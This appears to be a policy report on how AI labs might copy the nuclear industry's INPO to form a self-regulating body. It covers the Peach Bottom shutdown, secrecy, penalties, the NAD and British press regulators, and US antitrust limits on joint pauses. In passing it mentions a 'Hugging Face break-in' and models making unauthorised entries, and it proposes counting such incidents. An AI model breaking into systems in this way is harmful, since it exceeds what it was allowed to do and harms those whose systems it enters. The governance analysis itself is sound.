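INPO has made its inspections lighter since 2021. A full peer review now alternates with a smaller visit, so a plant has one or the other about every two years. The smaller visit can involve as few as four people if the plant is doing well. Between visits, INPO follows each plant's operating data and sends the plant's managers a summary twice a quarter.

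### Peach Bottom

INPO established its reputation with the case of Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by Philadelphia Electric. INPO's president, Zack Pate, recounted the history in a January 1988 letter to the company's board. Austin, a senior executive of the company, forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

INPO's inspectors reported declining performance at Peach Bottom in December 1984. A year later they gave the plant a 5, and Pate told the chief executive that the plant's standards were "unacceptably low". In June 1986 the NRC fined the company $200,000 for violations that showed, among other things, operator complacency. INPO inspected again in October, saw some improvement and raised the grade to 4.

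On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because of reports that operators were sleeping on duty. The company's own investigation produced allegations against essentially every control room operator. Witnesses described video games, rubber band fights and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

The National Commission credited INPO's concerns with prompting the shutdown, but according to Pate's letter, six engineers went to the NRC after managers failed to act on their complaints. The company had hired them from General Electric to make the operators more professional. INPO's inspectors could go anywhere in the plant, yet they had raised its grade less than five months before the shutdown. Operators are unlikely to sleep while an inspector is watching, so a body with full access still needs employees who will report what happens when no inspector is there.

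INPO had more influence once the plant had closed. Philadelphia Electric's recovery plan put most of the blame on the operators. INPO told a committee of the board that the real problem was the company's management, and a panel of industry advisers assembled by INPO agreed. In September 1987 INPO's inspectors lowered the grade to 5 again. When the company resisted showing INPO the records of its investigation, Pate insisted that a safety organisation had a right to the facts, and one of his managers eventually read the records.

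In his letter of January 1988, Pate asked the company to send copies to the insurer, the plant's other owners, the NRC and every member of its own board. He made this request openly, although *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes INPO as having leaked damaging information to the regulator. Several top executives then lost their jobs. The NRC's chairman wrote that the company needed substantial changes at all levels before Peach Bottom could restart (Zech, 1988), and the plant did not run again until 1989.

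INPO identified the problem at Peach Bottom early, but for 27 months the company kept the plant running without fixing it. According to the National Commission, a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown, yet Peach Bottom ran for almost 15 months after receiving one, until the NRC intervened. Once the plant was losing money every day, the company could no longer wait out INPO's criticism.

### The safety record

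American reactors have become much more reliable since INPO's early years. Jim Ellis, then INPO's chief executive, gave the figures to the oil spill commission in 2010, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. A typical reactor produced about 63 percent of its maximum output in the 1980s and about 91 percent by 2010. Automatic shutdowns, which happen when a safety system detects a problem, fell from about seven a year to none at the average reactor. Workers' routine radiation exposure fell to a sixth of its earlier level.

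Progress has since become harder. INPO wants to halve the number of serious events caused by equipment, operations, maintenance and engineering from its 2021 level, but admits that this is proving difficult. Automatic shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years of record lows.

Nobody knows how much of the improvement is due to INPO. All American operators joined it, so researchers can't compare members with non-members, which they could do for the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and companies installed better control rooms and trained more operators on simulators. NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), a report by the industry's trade association, credits INPO together with a strong regulator, the companies' own safety culture and rules that concentrate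 on the largest risks. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO's Jeff Place said the companies' own teams "deserve the bulk of the credit".

Part of the rise in output probably came from economic incentives. From the late 1990s, many states let power plants sell electricity at market prices, so an idle reactor cost its owner more. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram's *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012) found that this change and the sale of plants to larger operators were associated with a 10 percent improvement in operating performance, mostly because reactors spent less time shut down.

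The absence of another meltdown is weaker evidence of improved safety than it looks. In 1985 an NRC commissioner said the agency saw about a 50-50 chance of another severe accident within twenty years, according to *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the government watchdog group POGO. If the risk had stayed at that level, the chance of forty years without a severe accident would still have been 25 percent (0.5 × 0.5). The fall in automatic shutdowns is stronger evidence, because they used to happen hundreds of times a year across the industry.

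The industry also had at least one close call. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure. The corrosion had gone on for years while both INPO and the NRC were overseeing the plant. In 2003 INPO began special inspections for this kind of leak.

### Secrecy and its critics

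INPO argues that plant staff speak frankly only if they know their words will stay private. Its members are not allowed to share its reports with outsiders, and they try to keep the reports out of lawsuits.

In 1984 a campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, asked the NRC for reports on significant events at reactors that INPO had shared with the agency in confidence, and later sued for them. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), the D.C. Circuit ruled by seven votes to four that the NRC could withhold information that a company had provided voluntarily and would not normally publish.

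An earlier panel of the same court had asked for testimony from ordinary employees on whether publication would make them less willing to talk to INPO. The full court adopted a rule that made the answer irrelevant, so the case did not settle the question. The claim that publication would reduce candour is plausible, and aviation's experience with confidential reports supports it.

Secrecy could keep the public from learning about a hazard even when the government knew of it. The NRC sometimes decided not to issue a public notice because INPO had already warned the operators privately, according to GAO's *Nuclear regulation*, a 1991 report by Congress's audit office. In 1993 the campaign group compared INPO's secret inspection reports with the NRC's public ones and found a range of problems that the NRC had apparently neither investigated nor made public, according to the Los Angeles Times'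 *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*.

Other critics thought the NRC had left too much to the industry. POGO complained that the agency had closed more than half of 62 high-priority safety issues since 1984 without requiring operators to do anything. Further study may have shown that some of the risks were small, so that number alone doesn't prove neglect. INPO also took the industry's side at times. In the 1990s it accused NRC staff of interfering in plant management, and the NRC's chairman asked for an independent review (Energy Daily's *Industry slams NRC interference, Selin orders IG review*). The Union of Concerned Scientists has questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry funds it.

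The public can read the NRC's own ratings. For 2025, the agency put 90 of 95 reactors in the best of its five categories and the other five in the second, according to Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026). With so many reactors in the top category, people can learn little from the ratings about which plants are better run. INPO gave its top grade to only about 40 percent of plants in 2010, so its secret grades distinguished between plants much more finely. But if an AI body copied INPO's secrecy without a public regulator beside it, outsiders would lack even the limited information that the NRC's ratings provide.

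### Nuclear operators and AI labs

*Hostages of Each Other* has an obvious appeal for AI labs, and Amodei has told them to respond to the Hugging Face break-in as nuclear operators did to Three Mile Island. Researchers who look to nuclear power for lessons on domestic AI safety are generally optimistic, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). But nuclear operators had several advantages that AI labs lack.

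| Condition | Nuclear operators | AI labs |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Mostly regional monopolies when they founded INPO | Direct rivals for customers and researchers |
| Technology | A few reactor designs that run for decades | New models every few months |
| Government power | No company may run a reactor without a licence | No American licence to train a model |
| Insurance | A jointly owned insurer that expects INPO membership | No shared insurer |
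| Accidents | Agreed measures, such as automatic shutdowns | Disputed definitions |

**Competition.** An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would learn things that are very valuable to OpenAI. A power company in Georgia did not have this problem when it showed its plant to an engineer from Ohio, because the two companies did not share customers. The National Commission saw the problem in offshore drilling, where companies feared that inspections would reveal their technology to competitors. INPO's members have kept sharing safety information even though some of them now compete, but they all sell the same electricity and don't win customers by having a safer reactor design.

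An AI body could avoid this problem by using inspectors who work for no lab, such as the contracted assessors described earlier. But it would lose the benefits INPO gets from borrowed engineers, who know how a plant runs today and take good ideas back to their own plants. It could still borrow lab staff to inspect areas that reveal little about models, such as the physical security of data centres.

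The meeting of chief executives would be harder to copy. A lab graded 4 would have to reveal its grade to the companies best placed to hire away its staff. The body could instead show each lab its own grade and the others' grades without names, but that would put much less pressure on the worst performer.

**Technology.** An inspection every two years suits a reactor that runs for sixty years, but a lab may release several models between inspections. The body could keep up by monitoring labs' data continuously, as INPO now does with plants between visits, and by inspecting practices that change more slowly than models, such as how a lab controls access to its weights or responds to an alarm.

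Even with better scheduling, inspectors won't know what a well-run AI lab looks like. INPO could draw on the navy's 25 years of experience with reactors, but nobody has run superhuman AI systems safely for that long. An inspector could therefore judge whether a lab follows the best current practice, but not whether that practice is good enough.

At Peach Bottom, INPO needed a licensing regulator that could close the plant. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argued in April 2026 that no institution could compel a frontier lab to change, delay or withdraw a model. The labs cannot fix this themselves, because only a government can create a power to close them. They could, however, copy INPO's rule on reporting by having their self-governing body tell the state about any incident covered by California law that a member failed to report.

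President Trump ordered a reform of the NRC in May 2025, and NEI's *Accelerating NRC Reform* (2025) urged the agency to put more weight on deploying new reactors. If the NRC becomes slower to punish, companies may have less reason to listen to INPO.

**A shared insurer.** Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, would like the law to require frontier labs to insure against catastrophes, preferably through an insurer they own jointly. The insurer would act as the industry's self-regulator. He points out that nuclear operators had liability insurance from an ordinary insurer before Three Mile Island, and it did not prevent the accident. Owners of a joint insurer have more reason to police one another, because they pay for each other's losses.

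Labs could set up such an insurer without a law, but Trout expects that they wouldn't, partly because confident founders tend to buy too little insurance. It would also have less influence than NEIL. A reactor accident can destroy a plant worth billions of dollars, so its owner badly wants cover. The worst AI accidents would mainly hurt people outside the lab, and Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion. A rich lab might therefore go without insurance. A legal requirement would prevent that, but it wouldn't make insurance large enough to cover a catastrophe.

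**The nuclear industry agrees on what an accident is.** Everyone in it can recognise an automatic shutdown, and these used to happen often enough that counting them showed whether each reactor was improving. AI has no comparable count, and even the Hugging Face break-in didn't qualify as a critical safety incident in California.

If members reported every unauthorised entry by a model, the body could compare how often each member has failures of a kind that already happens. But the count would be a poor guide to the risk of catastrophe unless such failures tend to precede catastrophes. Nuclear engineers know why fewer shutdowns are a good sign, because they understand the physical steps from a failed pump to a meltdown. Researchers don't yet have nearly as good an understanding of how a misbehaving agent could lead to a disaster, and labs can't fix that by agreeing on what to count.

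## Penalties a private body can impose

A private body can take from a member only the benefits of membership or what the member has agreed by contract to give up. The reported plans for SAFA don't mention penalties, and Thomas calls enforcement the least developed part of the proposals for a supervised AI self-regulator. A voluntary body could still use a fairly wide range of penalties, but most of them harm a member only if customers, insurers or government agencies respond.

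### From a private warning to a referral

| Penalty | What makes it hurt | What blunts it |
|---|---|---|
| Private warning | Managers learn that the body knows about the breach and may go further | No outsider hears of it, so ignoring it costs nothing |
| Deadline for repair | Anyone can see whether the lab met the date | The lab can make a cosmetic change or ask for more time |
| Public naming | Customers, recruits, investors and lawmakers can react | The lab can dispute the finding, and people lose interest if it happens often |
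| Loss of a certification mark | Buyers can easily rule out models without the mark | The mark is worth little if few buyers look for it |
| Contractual fine | The lab loses money, and managers have to explain why | Members set the maximum, and a lab may resign and refuse to pay |
| Suspension | The lab loses its votes, committee seats and mark for a time | Other members may want its fees and cooperation back quickly |
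| Expulsion | The lab loses any business that depends on membership | The lab no longer has to follow the rules |
| Referral to a regulator | An agency can demand documents and go to court | The agency may lack a suitable law, enough staff or any interest |

The milder penalties suit a lab that made a mistake and is willing to fix it. Thomas suggests extra testing for a borderline model and stricter monitoring for a repeat offender. Both take up the lab's time but, unlike a fine, they also make the lab safer.

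Outside groups can already publicly name labs they think have broken the rules, as the Midas Project did when it accused OpenAI of breaking California's law, in the case Forlini reported. But a lab would find it harder to dismiss a finding made under rules it had helped write. The body could also make the lab display the finding on the model's web page, where customers would see it.

### Expelling a leading lab

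Expelling a leading lab would probably hurt the body more than the lab. The lab would keep its models, its researchers and most of its customers. The body would lose a large contributor and stop receiving reports from one of the companies people worry about most. The remaining members would also have less reason to hold back.

In January 2011 the publisher of the *Daily Express* and the *Daily Star* lost its membership of the Press Complaints Commission, then the British press's self-regulator, after it stopped paying its fees. The papers carried on as before, and the commission stopped handling complaints about them.

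Members of an AI body would know all this, so they might punish a small lab and negotiate with a large one. Automatic penalties would make that harder. For example, if a lab automatically lost its votes and its mark after missing two repair deadlines, nobody would have to propose punishing the company that paid a third of the budget. Suspension also allows the body to keep requiring the lab to report incidents. Even after expelling a lab, the body should keep sending it urgent security warnings, because an attack on its models could hurt people outside the dispute. A court might also treat expulsion as an illegal boycott by competitors.

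### How large a penalty has to be

A lab that is tempted to break a rule can compare what it would gain with what it would expect to lose. Let G be the gain, L the loss if the body catches and punishes the lab, and p the probability of that happening. On average the breach costs the lab p × L, so the penalty deters it only if

p × L > G, or equivalently L > G / p

Suppose a lab could make an extra $500 million by skipping a required test and launching a month early. If it has a 20 percent chance of being caught, the loss it would suffer when caught has to exceed $500 million / 0.2, or $2.5 billion, to deter it. In the earlier example, an attestation, employee reports and an assessor together raised the chance of detection to 64 percent, which would reduce the loss needed to about $780 million.

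Detecting breaches helps only if the body then punishes them. If it catches 20 percent of breaches but punishes only half of those, p is 10 percent and the loss has to exceed $5 billion.

Realistic fines are far smaller. The current British press regulator can fine a publisher up to £1 million, or about $1.3 million, and California's AI law allows up to $1 million per violation. Even a lab certain to pay $1 million would keep 99.8 percent of its $500 million gain. The founders could agree on higher fines, but a lab might resign to avoid one that exceeded the value of its membership. A deposit paid in advance would make fines easier to collect, but a lab could still ask a court to strike down a very large fine, because American courts generally refuse to enforce contract terms that set damages far above a reasonable estimate of the harm.

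Losing business could cost a lab much more. For example, a hypothetical lab might sell $12 billion a year to companies and $400 million a year to governments, and keep half of each sale as profit.

| What the lab loses | Total loss | Expected loss at 20 percent | Chance of punishment needed to outweigh $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A $1 million fine | $1 million | $0.2 million | No chance is high enough |
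| A $100 million deposit | $100 million | $20 million | No chance is high enough |
| All government sales for two years | $400 million | $80 million | No chance is high enough |
| A quarter of its company sales for a year | $1.5 billion | $300 million | 33 percent |
| The deposit and both kinds of sales | $2 billion | $400 million | 25 percent |

Even the last row falls short when the chance of punishment is only 20 percent, and it depends on customers actually leaving. A business that has built its products on one lab's model would be reluctant to switch because of a breach that didn't affect it. The threat would be more believable if buyers' contracts required suppliers to be in good standing with the body. A government could start with its own purchases, as Thomas suggests. An insurer could also require good standing, as the nuclear operators' insurer in effect does.

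This calculation applies to deliberate breaches. A lab whose staff forgot to run a test gained little from the mistake, so a warning and a deadline may be enough. A body whose penalties can't deter a breach worth $500 million to a lab could therefore still prevent many careless ones.

### The National Advertising Division

The American advertising industry has regulated itself without fines since 1971, when it set up the National Advertising Division (NAD) in response to calls for government regulation. NAD is part of the non-profit BBB National Programs. Companies, consumers and campaign groups can challenge a national advertisement, and NAD opens about a fifth of its cases itself. The advertiser has to produce evidence for its claims. If the evidence is too weak, NAD recommends changing or dropping the claims.

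Participation in National Advertising Division (NAD) reviews is voluntary. But if an advertiser refuses to take part or to follow a recommendation, NAD announces this in a press release and refers the case to a government agency. This is usually the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which gives these referrals priority. NAD may also alert platforms that carried the advertisement, such as Facebook.

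Advertisers reportedly comply with 97 percent of decisions by the National Advertising Division (NAD), according to *NAD Expands Its Referral Processes to Include Attorneys General*, an article by the law firm Olshan that credits the threat of referral. BBB National Programs, which runs NAD, put the figure at over 90 percent in *2022 NARB panel pool members announced*. In 2025 NAD closed 143 cases and referred 12 of them, or 8 percent, to the government, according to its *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2025* (2026).

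These rates probably overstate how much advertisers change. Verizon challenged T-Mobile's claim that customers could save 20 percent by switching, and T-Mobile lost the case and an appeal. It promised to comply, but Verizon complained that the revised advertisements conveyed the same message. After a review in October 2025, T-Mobile again agreed to comply and produced another version with a new disclaimer. In January 2026 the appeals board found that T-Mobile had made no genuine attempt to comply (BBB National Programs, *National Advertising Review Board Finds T-Mobile Failed to Comply with Panel Recommendations*, 2026). The board had decided to refer the case to the FTC, but T-Mobile then said it would ask NAD to reopen it and consider new evidence. A company can evidently keep running a disputed message for months by agreeing to comply each time and changing little.

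The FTC seldom takes a referred company to court. An FTC official who reviewed five and a half years of referrals reported that 2 percent had led to law enforcement action, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Associate Director for Advertising Practices Elucidates the Commission's Handling of Referrals*. One case that did go to court, over a supplement that supposedly eliminated grey hair, settled for $391,335 nearly three years after the referral. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's April Closing Letters* reported that the FTC declined to act on another referral in 2020, partly because of its resources and priorities.

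Yet most referrals had some effect. In an article republished by BBB National Programs, a NAD lawyer counted 38 referrals that the FTC closed between 2015 and 2018. In 14, the advertiser changed or dropped its claims, and in 13 it went back to NAD. The FTC investigated three more and took no further action, and it did nothing about the other eight. Few companies want a government lawyer reading their files, even if a lawsuit is unlikely. About two-thirds of the referrals in 2017 and 2018 involved advertisers that had never taken part in a NAD case. Regular participants may have more reason to cooperate, since they use the system against their competitors.

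An AI body could use complaints from rivals to find breaches, as the National Advertising Division (NAD) does. Competitors brought 106 of the 143 cases that NAD closed in 2025. Labs have the expertise to spot a doubtful safety claim and a commercial reason to report it. However, rivals would miss many of the worst breaches, because skipped tests and poorly protected models, unlike advertisements, are usually not public.

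The FTC could also act on NAD's referrals because false advertising was already illegal. A lab that skipped a test required only by a private body might have broken no law. The body could reduce this problem by having members promise publicly to follow its rules, because breaking a public promise can count as deceiving customers. In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million to settle FTC charges that included misrepresenting its compliance with an online advertising code. The FTC could seek a fine only because Google was already under an order from an earlier case. Members could also copy the body's standards into the safety frameworks they publish in California, where the state can penalise a large developer for not following its own framework.

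### The British press

British newspapers founded the Press Complaints Commission in 1991. It could not fine anyone, and its main sanction was to make a newspaper print a critical ruling. In 2009 *The Guardian* reported that phone hacking at the *News of the World* went far beyond the one reporter already convicted of it. The commission investigated and reported that it had found no evidence that the *News of the World* had misled it. It withdrew that report in July 2011, after the public learned that the paper had hacked the voicemail of Milly Dowler, a murdered schoolgirl.

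The government then appointed a judge, Brian Leveson, to lead an inquiry into the press. In November 2012 Leveson recommended a regulator independent of both the newspapers and the government, with the power to investigate publishers and fine them up to 1 percent of turnover, capped at £1 million. A separate organisation would check that the regulator met these conditions. Parliament passed a measure that would have exposed publishers outside an approved regulator to higher legal costs, but ministers never brought it into force and Parliament repealed it in 2024.

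Most large publishers instead joined the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which the industry launched in 2014 and which has never applied for official recognition. After a standards investigation, IPSO can fine a member up to £1 million and charge it for the cost of the investigation, according to IPSO's *Press standards*. It can also end a publisher's membership. *Three years on… IPSO is ready to carry out first standards investigation* (Ponsford, 2017) reports that by December 2017 IPSO had appointed a panel of six independent and three industry members to carry out these investigations.

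*Untrusted and unaccountable* (Sparkes and Chivers, 2026), an article for the campaign group Hacked Off, reports that IPSO has never fined a member or opened a standards investigation. In 2025 IPSO received over 6,500 complaints and upheld 53. The low number of upheld complaints proves little on its own, because many complaints may have been duplicates, groundless or outside IPSO's remit. But it seems unlikely that no newspaper did anything that deserved a fine in more than eleven years.

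IPSO, the UK press regulator, publicly spoke of penalties for serious or systemic breaches, but its regulations allow an investigation only where breaches may have been both serious and systemic, according to Wragg (2019) in *The Times, IPSO and the mystery of the systematic breaches sanction*. This rules out investigating a single serious breach or a long series of minor ones. Wragg also argued that IPSO depends on its members' consent, so a fine could threaten its existence.

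The *Jewish Chronicle*, a weekly newspaper, came closest to an investigation. After a run of complaints, critics called on IPSO to make the paper the subject of its first standards investigation (Press Gazette's *Jewish Chronicle faces calls to be first subject of IPSO standards investigation*). IPSO monitored the paper instead. Complaints about accuracy had fallen markedly by June 2022, and the monitoring ended in February 2023. Press Gazette reported that an outside reviewer, Bill Jeffrey, acknowledged that critics took the case as proof that IPSO would never use its "nuclear" option.

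The monitoring may well have helped that newspaper more than a fine would have. But other publishers could conclude that repeated breaches would bring advice but no fine. Hacked Off's *IPSO flounders after damning report exposes its impotence* objected to calling fines a nuclear option, since IPSO need not impose the maximum and could fine a newspaper £100. This is a good argument for giving an AI body small penalties that it uses routinely. If it can fine a lab only after a long investigation into an exceptional scandal, it will probably never fine one.

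The Press Recognition Panel, which was set up to assess British press regulators, was more critical. In the panel's *New report* (2024), chair Kathryn Cearns blamed "regulatory capture" by publishers and said IPSO had no adequate way to deter a newspaper from repeating bad behaviour.

NAD can't fine anyone, and IPSO never has, so neither deters companies by collecting fines. But NAD can refer a company that won't cooperate to a government agency, which advertisers don't control. IPSO has no equivalent, partly because a government agency that judged newspapers' conduct could threaten press freedom. That objection would be weaker if an AI body referred a lab to an agency for something like a missing safety test.

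### A fair hearing

Labs would be judging their competitors, so an accused lab could reasonably suspect that its rivals wanted to delay its product. Before imposing any public penalty, the body should tell the lab in writing which rule it may have broken and on what evidence, and give it time to answer. It also has to decide without long delay. NAD decides simple cases in 20 business days, whereas IPSO takes five to six months on average to rule on a complaint, according to Sparkes and Chivers. In six months, a lab could have earned most of what it hoped to gain from an early launch and replaced the model.

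A private body that moves too fast can be sued and end up retracting its demands. In October 2025 AT&T ran a commercial calling T-Mobile "the master of breaking promises", and pointed out in a press release that NAD had asked T-Mobile to correct its claims 16 times in four years. A day later NAD demanded that AT&T withdraw the commercial and the press release, because its rules forbid companies from using its decisions for promotion. AT&T sued, and asked the court to find that the rules were largely unenforceable against it (Broadband Breakfast's *AT&T Sues Advertising Watchdog, Says Recent Campaign Did Not Violate Rules*, 2025). In December NAD retracted its demand and AT&T dropped the case (MediaPost's *NAD Retracts Demand That AT&T Pull Ad Criticizing T-Mobile*). An AI lab could also afford to sue, so a body of AI labs would need clear rules, signed consent to its procedures and enough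 money to defend its decisions.

The people who investigate a breach should not also decide the case. Three of the nine members of IPSO's panel come from the industry, but on an AI panel those three would probably work for the accused lab's rivals. They might gain from a guilty verdict, and they would see evidence useful to their employers. The body could leave the decision to independent members and let experts from other labs give technical advice only on evidence that contains no secrets.

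Appeals should go to people who did not make the original decision. NAD's appeals board draws its panels from a pool of advertisers, agencies and members of the public, and a company that loses has five business days to accept the decision or face referral, according to BBB National Programs. The board upheld NAD's decision in all eight appeals it heard in 2025. This may be because NAD decides cases carefully or because the panels defer to it, and outsiders can judge which only by reading the reasons given for the decisions. In Thomas's supervised design, a lab could appeal to the body's board, then to the supervising agency and finally to a federal court. A voluntary body has no agency above it, but it could let an outside arbitrator hear the final appeal.

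Secret evidence makes all this harder. Under NAD's 2014 procedures, an advertiser could submit confidential material that its challenger would not see, but had to give the challenger a comprehensive summary of the methods and results, according to *Dispute Resolution*. In The Rose Sheet's *NAD Fed Up With ‘Confidentiality’ Cop-Outs; Are Advertisers ‘Hiding The Ball’?*, NAD complained that some companies abused the arrangement by claiming confidentiality without adequate reasons.

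A company may also refuse to take part if it doesn't trust its opponent. While AT&T's lawsuit was pending, T-Mobile declined to defend claims about its 5G network in an NAD case AT&T had brought, citing "serious confidentiality concerns", according to MediaPost's *T-Mobile Refuses To Participate In NAD Proceeding*. NAD referred T-Mobile to the FTC and state attorneys general. American trade disputes offer a stricter model, in which lawyers who sign a protective order may see the other side's confidential data but may not show it to their clients.

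An AI body could prove some breaches, such as a late report or a missed repair deadline, without seeing a lab's confidential information. For the others, it could borrow NAD's rule that a company must support its own claims. In 2025, for example, NAD recommended that an advertiser modify a claim that its AI product raised productivity, because the study behind the claim had measured only whether people felt more productive. A lab that said it had tested a model would have to show the results to an independent assessor. If the lab refused, the body could truthfully announce that the lab had not shown that it complied, without claiming that it had skipped the test.

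Evidence from employees needs more care. If only three people knew that a manager had cancelled a test, a summary of the employee's report detailed enough for the lab to answer could reveal who made it. A vague summary would protect the employee but leave the lab unable to defend itself. The body should not punish a lab on such a report alone. It could send an assessor to look for records of the test and base its case on those, which the lab could see and dispute.

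## What competition law allows rivals to agree

The members of an AI body would be competitors, and competition law limits what competitors may agree to do. Under American competition (antitrust) law, labs could probably share security warnings and develop common tests without much risk. Agreeing to delay their models would be much riskier, as would expelling a rival in some circumstances.

### Why agreements between rivals are suspect

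Customers benefit from competition because they can leave a company that charges too much or stops improving its product. Suppose three labs each charge $20 a month and would like to charge $30. A lab that raises its price alone will lose customers to the other two, but if all three raise it together, customers have no cheaper lab to switch to. An agreement to hold back better models can hurt customers in a similar way, because they keep paying $20 for an older product.

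The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade", and American courts apply it in two main ways. They usually treat agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output as illegal per se, which means the companies can't defend an agreement by showing that it did some good. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, using the facts of each case to decide whether the agreement helps competition more than it harms it. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, thought that most joint safety work would probably survive this review.

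The Justice Department, the FTC and state attorneys general can sue over an illegal agreement. So can customers, who can recover three times what they lost. If 10 million subscribers proved that an illegal six-month delay had made a $20-a-month subscription worth 5 percent less, they would have lost $1 a month each, or $60 million in total. The court would award them $180 million, and they could collect all of it from any one of the labs in the agreement.

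A lab that slows down alone doesn't break this part of the law, because it has agreed with nobody. In September 2026, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They claim the labs made an illegal agreement on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly welcomed Amodei's call for a slowdown. The subscribers don't object to a lab deciding on its own to slow down, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

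The subscribers will have to prove that the executives reached an agreement, rather than just voicing similar opinions. An agreement would be much easier to prove against members of a self-governing body, because they would have signed its rules. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) points out that the features that make a joint pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties, are also evidence of an agreement.

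### Sharing warnings and writing standards

| What members agree to do | Legal risk | What the risk mainly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Share vulnerabilities | Low | Whether they also reveal prices, customers or release dates |
| Develop common test methods | Low | Whether the tests favour some companies' products |
| Require a minimum level of safety before release | Moderate | Whether the requirement rests on evidence and leaves each lab to choose its own release date |
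| Delay models together or cap their capability | High | Whether a court sees a limit on output |
| Exclude a firm | Low to high | Whether the firm can compete without being a member |

A lab that warns others about a jailbreak tells them little about its commercial plans. But a warning about an unreleased model could reveal its release date, so the body's staff should remove that date before passing the warning on.

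Common test methods are also fairly safe, because customers can use the results to compare products and each lab still decides what to release. Requiring a minimum result is riskier. If members agree not to release a model until it passes a test, a well-prepared lab can still launch as soon as it is ready, whereas an agreement not to release any model before June would hold back every member. But a test requirement can also harm competition if some members design it to keep out a rival.

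The Supreme Court dealt with a standard of this kind in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988). A private association wrote the electrical code that many American states and cities adopted as law. The code approved steel tubing for electrical wires, and a maker of plastic tubing asked the association to approve its product too. Steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. The companies had broken none of the association's rules, and they said that burning plastic could give off toxic fumes, but the Court held that they could still be liable under antitrust law.

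The Court said that private standards can help competition when they rest on objective expert judgement and the procedure keeps out biased votes. An AI body whose members all keep their weights secret would therefore need good evidence for any rule that made open-weight models hard to approve. The body would also be safer if independent members made the final decision, after a public comment period in which companies the rule would exclude could object.

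### Safety as a defence

A joint delay would be the body's greatest legal risk, because it limits what members sell. The labs would argue that the delay made everyone safer, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics stopped engineers from competing on price for a job. The society argued that low bids would lead to poor work and endanger the public. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public.

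The labs could argue that their case differs from the engineers' because an AI catastrophe could kill people who never bought anything from a lab, whereas an engineer's client could choose a more careful engineer. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient for this reason, though no company's lawyers would want to rely on it.

The risk also depends on how the labs arrange a pause. Felstead examined a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a lab stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other labs then stop work on similar models until someone has investigated the danger and put precautions in place. The legal risk is small if each lab decides for itself whether to stop, but a court could well condemn outright a contract to stop together.

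The labs could instead each sign a separate contract with the same auditor and promise to stop whenever the auditor reported a failure at any of them. Felstead considers this easier to defend, especially if the auditor is independent and the tests leave little room for discretion. But one lab's failure would still keep another lab's product off the market. A self-governing body that ordered pauses would be harder to defend, because labs would sit on its board. OpenAI's proposed limits on capability raise the same problem if labs adopt them by agreement. Labs would face no antitrust risk in obeying a law that required the pause.

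### The carmakers' smog case

Courts and officials have reason to be wary of rivals who cooperate on safety. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association over pollution controls. The companies had researched these controls together and shared their patents since the 1950s. The department alleged that they had also agreed not to compete, so that no company would install a new device before the others or advertise that its cars were cleaner.

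According to the complaint, the carmakers told California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models, although they could have done so a year earlier. They met the earlier date after California approved devices made by other companies. The carmakers settled in 1969 without admitting the allegations, so no court decided whether they were true. The settlement barred them from agreeing on when to install pollution controls and from exchanging confidential research on them. It also required them to license their existing patents on the technology free of charge.

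Joint research can slow safety work as well as speed it up. A carmaker that expects to share any invention with its rivals gains little by inventing it first, and if none of them moves ahead, regulators can't point to one company as proof that the others could do better. Labs could similarly slow safety work without meaning to, if they came to treat the body's minimum standard as enough. The body's rules should therefore explicitly allow any member to exceed the standard, adopt a safeguard early and advertise that it has done so.

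### Expelling a competitor

If members expel a lab, the lab may sue them for organising a boycott. The leading case on private discipline is *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963). The exchange had ordered its members to cut their private telephone and teletype lines to two Dallas securities firms, and refused to tell the firms why or hear their side. The Supreme Court said cutting the lines would ordinarily be an illegal boycott. Federal law required the exchange to police its members, and that duty could have justified the order if the exchange had followed a fair procedure.

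A voluntary AI body would have no such law to rely on, so a court would be more likely to follow *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985). A buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops had expelled one of them without notice or a hearing. The Court held that the lack of a hearing did not make the expulsion illegal, and that a hearing would not have excused an otherwise illegal expulsion. The expulsion would be automatically illegal only if the cooperative had market power or controlled something the shop needed to compete. Nobody had shown either, so the lower court had to apply the rule of reason.

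The more business a lab loses by being expelled, the stronger its case against the body in court, so expulsion is legally safest when it has the least effect. The body would do best to expel labs only for breaking published rules and to readmit them once they comply.

### Safeguards and official clearance

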